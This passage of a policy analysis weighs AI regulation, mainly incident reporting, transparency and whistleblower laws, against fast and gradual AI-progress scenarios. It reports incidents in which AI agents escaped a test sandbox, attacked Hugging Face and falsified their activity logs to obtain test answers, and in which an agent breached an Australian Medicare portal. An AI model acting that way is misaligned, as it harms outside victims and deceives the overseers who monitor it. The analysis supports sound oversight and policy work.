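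A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who was right. This is a good defence of forecasts about milestones, such as when AI will pass a particular test, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts. It doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, because no forecaster could ever score them.

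The objection applies only in part to the probability of the fast scenario, because that probability is partly a forecast about milestones. It applies more strongly to the payoffs. The −100 in the example could stand for a certain loss of $100 billion or a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 trillion, and for the second, someone had to guess the chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that policies have uncertain effects "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

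Reporting is still better than doing nothing, whatever the value of p or the size of the disaster, as long as the rule does some good in the fast scenario and no net harm in the gradual one. But this doesn't settle whether to choose reporting or licensing. A government that adopts only the reporting rule because it declines to estimate p makes the same choice as one that puts p below 29%. Narayanan and Kapoor's value pluralism gives them another reason to choose reporting alone, since licensing restricts freedom on disputed grounds. Someone who agrees might require p to be well above 29% before supporting licensing. But that is a principle about legitimate government, and its supporters would have to defend it even if everyone accepted the payoffs.

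Manski also describes two well-known decision rules that use no probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which in the example is licensing, at −40. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again licensing, at 20.1 against 50 for reporting. So avoiding probabilities doesn't automatically favour light rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) similarly applied minimax regret to 100 versions of the models that economists use to set climate policy, and found that it favoured faster emissions cuts.

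Minimax regret also has weaknesses. When a planner is choosing between two options in two scenarios, and neither option is better in both, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a subsidy for data centres that would yield +40 in the gradual scenario and −300 in the fast one. The largest regret from licensing rises to 60, because the subsidy does so much better in the gradual scenario, while the largest regret from reporting stays at 50. The rule now selects reporting, even though it would never select the subsidy itself. The statistician Herman Chernoff thought that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that this is no reason to reject minimax regret, because when it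 selects a single option, that option is never dominated. But depending on the list is a serious drawback in politics, where interested parties help to write it. The 29% figure is safer in this respect because it compares two options directly, and adding a third doesn't change it.

### A light rule now and a strict one later

In the example, the government chooses only once, but a real government could begin with reporting and turn to licensing if the fast scenario seemed to be happening. Winter and Bullock favour this approach and suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. IFP's version would set thresholds for risky automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power to safety work or to serving customers.

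If the switch came early enough to gain the full benefit of licensing, the sequence would yield −40 in the fast scenario and +0.1 in the gradual one. No other option does better in either scenario, so the sequence would have no regret in both senses. If the switch came late and gained only half of the extra benefit, the payoff in the fast scenario would be −65, and licensing immediately would be the better choice if that scenario were more than about 45% likely. If the switch came too late to help, that threshold would return to 29%. A false alarm in the gradual scenario would also impose some of the burden of licensing without any benefit.

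Economists have long held that waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, notes that waiting is a true option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, can lose only a limited amount in the meantime, and will have a meaningful decision to make at the end.

A government that waits may not be able to act when it needs to. A Congress that passes few laws might not pass a licensing law in time, and an agency could not enforce one unless it had already spent years building up expert staff and secure testing facilities.

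A trigger based on an AI capability milestone may also fail to settle whether to act. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, yet policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They doubt that automatic triggers would work well, because people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives. Writing the trigger into law would avoid another vote, but legislators would have to choose the right trigger years ahead.

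The loss from waiting may not be limited either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins when AI has fully automated software engineering. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay progress by no more than 12 months. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in the period would exceed the cap 57 times over. Bringing it under the cap takes at least 17.2 months, even if a company puts all its computing power into safety research. The regulator has 30 months in total, so on these figures that research could start at most about 13 months late. But if the research is only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it takes the full 30 months and has to start immediately.

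Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the 13-month figure is only an illustration. Gan also notes that safety research may be more productive later, which is a reason to save some of it. But whatever the numbers are, a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show how a light rule can be safe. In their model, a developer privately learns about the dangers of a technology while developing it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. The policy with the best worst case lets research proceed freely up to a hard limit, and moves that limit only as the regulator's own knowledge improves. Without a hard limit, each stretch of work without a disaster can make the developer just optimistic enough to continue, and the harm to the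 public has no upper bound. On this analysis, starting with a light rule is reasonable if the hard limit exists from the beginning and the regulator has its own expertise. A planner should therefore test a reporting rule with such a limit separately from a reporting rule alone.

### Questions for each measure

For a real measure, the test comes down to these questions:

- Who must do what, and by when?
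- Does the measure beat doing nothing in both the fast and the gradual scenario, and would it still do so if the government abused it?
- Who else has to act before anyone benefits?
- Which alternative would do better in the fast scenario, and by how much?
- Could a government repeal the measure if it proved mistaken, or tighten it quickly enough if it proved too weak?
- How likely would the fast scenario have to be for the verdict to change?

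## Incident reporting

An incident-reporting rule requires AI developers to tell a government when a model causes serious harm or escapes control. Most lists of no-regret policies include such a rule, but its benefit depends on how it is drafted.

Two state laws and two federal bills show the range of choices in the United States. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its reporting provisions come from *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text. The amended law closely follows California's, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the US House of Representatives, Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, and Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026),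 drafted in July.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
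- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. Roughly, a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control, and a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

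Only the deception trigger applies before anyone is harmed. The journalist Jason Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The final statute defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. In the chapter on whistleblowers, a theft of model weights qualifies if it damages property, but in the chapter on reporting it qualifies only if someone is hurt. New York adopted the narrower definition.

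The FRONTIER Act keeps California's four triggers but removes the injury condition from the first two, so any loss of control or theft of weights is reportable. The act doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether an agent that exceeds its permissions for ten minutes before an engineer stops it would qualify.

The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further by covering models' behaviour as well as their capabilities. Developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems, and any abilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the making of weapons. They would also have to report evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research unprompted, if they believe this could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. This last requirement would alert the government to the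 feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027*, which none of the other regimes treats as an incident.

The EU defines a serious incident mainly by its effects: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

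A definition based on injury or damage suits Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview, because it gives governments a record of which products fail, how often and for whom. Kokotajlo and his colleagues' worldview needs a definition based on behaviour, because the most useful warnings of losing control of an AI inside the company developing it are events that hurt nobody.

SB 53 is a poor fit for both views. A medical chatbot that injures a single patient through bad advice causes the kind of everyday harm that Narayanan and Kapoor would want to count, but it matches none of the law's four reporting triggers. The law also makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes injury, which removes most of the early warning that Kokotajlo wants.

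### Near misses and internal models

Of the American texts, only the AI Incident Reporting Act has an explicit rule on near misses. A developer must report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented, for example because a user lacked the skill or the intention to do damage. The rule doesn't require a report if the developer's own safeguards stopped the incident. That keeps the number of reports down, but it also means the government can't tell from them whether a safeguard stops one attack a year or a thousand.

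All four American texts cover models that a company uses only internally. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act require incident reports to state whether they concern internal use. They also require large developers to send the government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. The EU rules are less clear on internal use, because the AI Act applies to models on the European market and may not cover a model still in testing.

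Tests need separate treatment because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. The AI Incident Reporting Act excludes behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. Without such an exclusion, the companies that test most thoroughly would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. A broader exclusion would let a company dismiss a real escape as part of an experiment.

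### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

| Regime | Main triggers | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe, dangerous deception | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
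| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm, serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, access to weights, catastrophe, dangerous deception | US Department of Commerce | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous behaviour and abilities, near misses | US Department of Commerce | 7 days from reasonable belief | $2 million per day |

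California, New York and the FRONTIER Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company that spends a month deciding whether an event qualifies could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of that month. New York's deadline can start earlier, once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But no deadline in the table starts while the company is unaware of the incident, so a company that notices an incident late because it was careless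 gets more time to report it.

The maximum penalties for long reporting delays differ greatly. For a 60-day delay, the maximum is $1 million under California's SB 53, $60 million under the FRONTIER Act and $120 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, but its penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A report also has to reach someone who can use it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, must review developers' reports and may forward them to the federal government. New York will charge large developers to fund its office. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

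### Confidentiality and the power to investigate

Every regime in the table keeps at least some reports confidential, because a description of how a model bypassed its safeguards could help an attacker. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and, starting in January 2027, requires an annual summary with the companies' names removed. New York's first summary is due a year later. No regulator has yet published a count of reports under these laws.

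Even a published count would be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that companies had interpreted the reporting criteria narrowly, or that they had ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

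The AI Incident Reporting Act offers developers the strongest protection. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and they could punish the underlying conduct if they proved it from other evidence. The protection makes it safer for a company to be candid, but a regulator who learned of a serious weakness from a report might have to establish the same facts from other evidence before requiring the company to fix it.

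The bill partly makes up for this with powers to inspect records, issue subpoenas and require witnesses to testify, but only to check whether companies comply with the reporting duty. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable powers. California instead relied on its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. As Joe Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Bonta subpoenaed the company around the beginning of October.

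Before that, the outside evidence about the Hugging Face attack came from investigators OpenAI had chosen to admit. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a report in late August. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate, and an official with subpoena power would not have to accept either limit.

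### Three incidents from 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, and agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

California officials concluded that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. No one had been physically hurt, so the loss-of-control trigger didn't apply. The deception trigger is a closer call, because falsified logs look like an attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring and a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception. Even so, that trigger would have required a report only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The officials answered on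 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings. New York uses the same definition and would probably have reached the same result.

Both federal bills would have required a report to the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours after it had good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it would have had seven days, if the department had already designated the models as covered. The exclusion for tests would probably not have applied, because the test was not designed to make the agents attack an outside company. In Europe, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code of Practice requires signatories to report such breaches to the AI Office within five days, but this would apply only if the AI Act covered the models.

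In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California and New York would again have required a report only if someone had been injured. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, so OpenAI would have had seven days to report the breach after learning of it. The FRONTIER Act would have given it 72 hours if the episode counted as a loss of control. The EU's five-day rule might also have applied.

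But none of these reports would have gone to Australia. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Commerce Department share reports with other US agencies and has no procedure for warning a foreign government. Neither bill's reporting provisions require a company to tell the victim. Australia would have depended on an American official deciding to pass the warning on, or on a law of its own.

The third case was much smaller. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026).

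Probably none of the five regimes would have required a report. Anyone can submit a tip to a public website, so the model did not break into anything, and nobody was injured. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, inexpensive models. The best argument for a report is that the model got around a safeguard, which the AI Incident Reporting Act covers, but the Commerce Department might never designate such a small model. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice the incident sooner, because that would have required better monitoring of its own models.

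| Incident | California and New York | EU | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Not according to California officials, though arguable | Perhaps, within 5 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 7 days |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | No | Perhaps, within 5 days | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, within 7 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | No | No | Probably not |

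OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within weeks, though SB 53 did not require it to. Any estimate of what a reporting duty adds therefore has to account for the disclosure companies would make voluntarily. A duty would have added most in the Medicare case, where the delay lasted months. Mission Local also mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on a German website in May, which the public learned about only through Reuters.

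### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

Other industries have spent decades learning why people fail to report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

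The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and publish the reports for others to study. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

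NASA warns against using the number of reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System to estimate how often problems occur, because reporting is voluntary. The system is useful mainly because analysts can find the same misleading chart or confusing instruction in many separate reports and can warn people at competing airlines.

Some of this would transfer to AI. Developers whose agents run on similar software may share weaknesses, as TWA and United shared an ambiguous landing approach. But removing names would work less well because AI has only a few leading companies, and a knowledgeable reader could often guess which one had filed a report. NASA's system also protects the individual pilot, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act protects the company, so an engineer who sees something alarming may still be afraid to report it if their employer prefers not to.

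Regulators can miss most problems when the people who notice them have no duty to report them, as happened with medical devices in the US. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More serious problems were even less likely to be reported. At the time, manufacturers had a legal duty to report but hospitals did not, so the FDA depended on hospitals telling manufacturers first. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

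The AI laws have a similar gap. They require developers to report incidents, although the first to notice a failure may be a hospital using a model or the owner of a website that an agent has attacked. In California, members of the public can submit reports, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review those from developers.

Device law also has a sensible test for near misses. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Applied to AI, this test would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, because agents that break into a company's servers could do much worse damage in a hospital's. It would probably exclude the false tip. A broad reporting duty can produce too many reports, however. The FDA now receives over two million device reports a year, far more than its staff could investigate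 individually.

AI regulators could face the same problem. Agents often work around obstacles while completing ordinary tasks, so a strict reading of "circumvent safeguards" in the AI Incident Reporting Act might cover many trivial episodes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a separate hub that would collect both "incidents", which have caused harm, and "hazards", which could. The hub could accept minor failures like the Philadelphia tip without putting them in the same queue as an escaped model.

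### How reporting performs in each scenario

In the gradual scenario, reports show where products fail, and regulators and customers can use them to demand better products. This benefit requires a definition of an incident that includes ordinary harm, as the EU's does. The direct cost is small if only a few companies file a few dozen reports a year. SB 53 would produce few useful reports in this scenario because only very severe incidents trigger reporting, though it would also cost very little.

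In the fast scenario, incident reports are valuable only if they cover models inside the company and reach someone who can act within days. The official response to the Hugging Face attack took months. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and California's legislature held its hearing in August. That month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to write new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom announced the next steps on 18 November. This is quick for a government, but if AI research were moving several times faster than today, a company might train more than one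 new generation of models in that time.

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the first step forward by weeks at most. The remaining delay came from officials deciding what to do and whether they had the authority to do it. A third House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is meant to reduce that delay. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would combine incident reports with a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. In the EU, the European Commission already has a similar power and can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Such powers make reports far more useful in the fast scenario, but a government could abuse them, so a planner has to test the powers separately from the reporting duty.

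Officials can also abuse the duty to report. If a law makes almost any misbehaviour by a model reportable and fines companies $2 million a day for failing to report it, most developers will break the law at some point, and an official can choose which of them to punish. The AI Incident Reporting Act forbids governments from using a report's contents against the company that filed it, but this doesn't protect a company accused of failing to file one. The FRONTIER Act's shorter list of reportable incidents leaves less room for selective enforcement, especially if regulators define loss of control clearly. Reports of dangerous abilities are also attractive to spies, and a leak could help an attacker in either scenario.

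A definition that proves too narrow should be easy to change. Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated", but the law's required annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department add kinds of reportable activity the same way.

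An incident reporting rule comes close to a no-regret measure if it covers loss of control even when no one is injured, includes internal models, and sends reports to a competent office. Such a rule costs little in the gradual scenario, and an early warning could be very valuable in the fast one. An injury-based rule like California's also costs little, but in the fast scenario its first report may come too late to be useful. It could even do harm if officials took a lack of reports as evidence that nothing was wrong.

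## Transparency rules and whistleblower protection

Incident reports cover failures that have already happened. Transparency rules require developers to publish how they test their models and what they plan to do if one proves dangerous. Whistleblower protection covers employees who report a danger their company has kept quiet about.

### What companies could disclose

"Transparency" can mean at least five kinds of information, each useful to different people.

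| Information | Main readers | Use in the gradual scenario | Use in the fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a document on how a developer assesses and manages severe risks | Regulators, customers, the company's own staff | Holding a company to its promises | Learning in advance at what point a company has promised to stop |
| Test results | Business customers, independent researchers, security agencies | Choosing products and finding flaws | Preparing defences before a dangerous ability spreads |
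| The values a company trains its model to follow | Users, researchers | Telling a fault from a deliberate design choice | Checking the conduct of models that help to build their successors |
| Progress in automating AI research | Governments, forecasters | Seeing that no sharp acceleration is under way | Getting an early warning of one |
| The science of AI progress | Scientists, forecasters, competitors | Better research and forecasts | Better forecasts, but possibly faster rivals too |

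IFP suggests several measures of automation that companies could publish, including how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people review the AI's work, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Both alarming and steady figures would be useful, since steady ones would give a government grounds for holding back strict rules. The science of AI progress means more general findings, such as how much a model improves for a given increase in computing power.

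### The case for disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended disclosure backed by outside checks. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and the report uses examples from earlier industries to show what can happen when companies withhold such knowledge.

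By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they publicly stressed doubt. The first federally required warning, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception and led to a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. The oil industry behaved similarly. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with considerable accuracy. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

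The report's third case, about timing, is the Morris worm, a student's program that infected 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day in 1988. Researchers had known for years about the kind of weaknesses it exploited, but by then the internet's basic design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act early, while companies are still forming their habits.

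They expect disclosure to be little burden, because companies already produce most of the information for their own use and competitors already know much of it. They also think the public should usually be able to read what companies disclose, since journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

The tobacco and oil cases support some kinds of disclosure better than others. Companies in both industries published positions that contradicted their own research, so requiring them to publish a policy on health or climate risks might have produced more such statements. Requiring them to publish their research findings, with penalties for misleading the public, would have addressed the problem more directly. The report accepts that transparency alone is not enough, and its main examples of successful regulation (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) all set standards for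 the product itself.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models that developers use only internally. Developers must review the framework every year and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

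When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith.

From January 2027, New York's amended RAISE Act will impose nearly the same publication duties. It will also require large developers to file a statement identifying certain owners, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York's regulator, unlike California's, will have broad power to write further rules. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York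 RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Under the EU's rules, more of this material goes to regulators. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must keep a safety framework and assess it at least once a year. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a list of what changed and why. The AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of the data they use to train general-purpose models.

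The American state laws leave out much of what the table above lists. They do not require companies to disclose the values they train models to follow, their progress in automating research, or the science behind it. OpenAI voluntarily publishes its models' intended values in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in Claude's constitution.

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage (2026), in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, argues that these laws require companies to publish a policy, but don't require it to be good. He writes that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing its policy "even if it's garbage", and he expects the RAISE Act to add only a requirement that the policy be detailed. Nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the policy. Brundage leads an organisation that promotes independent audits, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the text of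 SB 53 largely supports him. It requires developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities without specifying what those thresholds should be.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), concedes part of the point in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that frontier companies "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

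The objection needs qualifying because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, and to word their commitments vaguely so that they are difficult to break.

Legislators also weakened California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they took effect. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. New York cut its penalty for a first violation by the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

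In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defends it as a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* supports him on what could become law. It compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those that mirrored industry practice passed. The laws that passed are easy to obey but have limited benefit, because they mostly require what leading companies were already doing.

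### What companies have disclosed

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to effects on the economy. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

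IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly better than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Since companies choose whether to sign, this is weak evidence that the Code made them more open.

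Companies published many test results but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a high score means less if the model was trained on the answers.

The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law works. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides some later evidence by comparing successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Across eight revisions that companies had explained publicly, Zhu found 392 meaningful changes to commitments. The companies' explanations did not clearly identify 64% of these changes. For about half of that 64%, the explanations mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had changed, and for the rest they gave no indication of the change.

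Zhu also looked at the direction of the changes, this time including four revisions that xAI made without explanation. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. Google DeepMind, for instance, once defined a threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The old wording would have been more useful for detecting the start of the fast scenario.

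Zhu used AI models for much of the classification behind these figures, and no second person checked it independently. The models disagreed about which announcements were clear and which were partial, although the main pattern remained. The share of revisions with unclear explanations was slightly higher after SB 53 took effect (67%) than before (60%), but there were only five revisions before and three after. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

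There is little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to three things: most frameworks are new, little information is public, and there are no standard outside audits. The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against deception or research sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

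OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Publication allowed an outside group to spot a possible breach within days, but neither the group nor the public could determine whether one had occurred.

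### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who can tell that a company has broken a promise about an internal model. But as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* explains, most existing US whistleblower protections apply to people who report violations of the law, and few US laws cover AI. An engineer who sees a model display a dangerous ability in testing may therefore have no protected way to report it.

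SB 53 narrows this gap in California. The law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks. It also protects employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, even though developers hire them for some risk evaluations.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give national protection to people who report security vulnerabilities in AI, AI-related violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, so the protection could apply before anyone was hurt.

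A worker who suffered retaliation would first go to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal district court. The right to sue matters most when the government is unsympathetic, because officials could stall a case for only six months. Asterisk points out that a hostile department could still issue a hasty decision before the deadline. However, it would have to defend that decision publicly.

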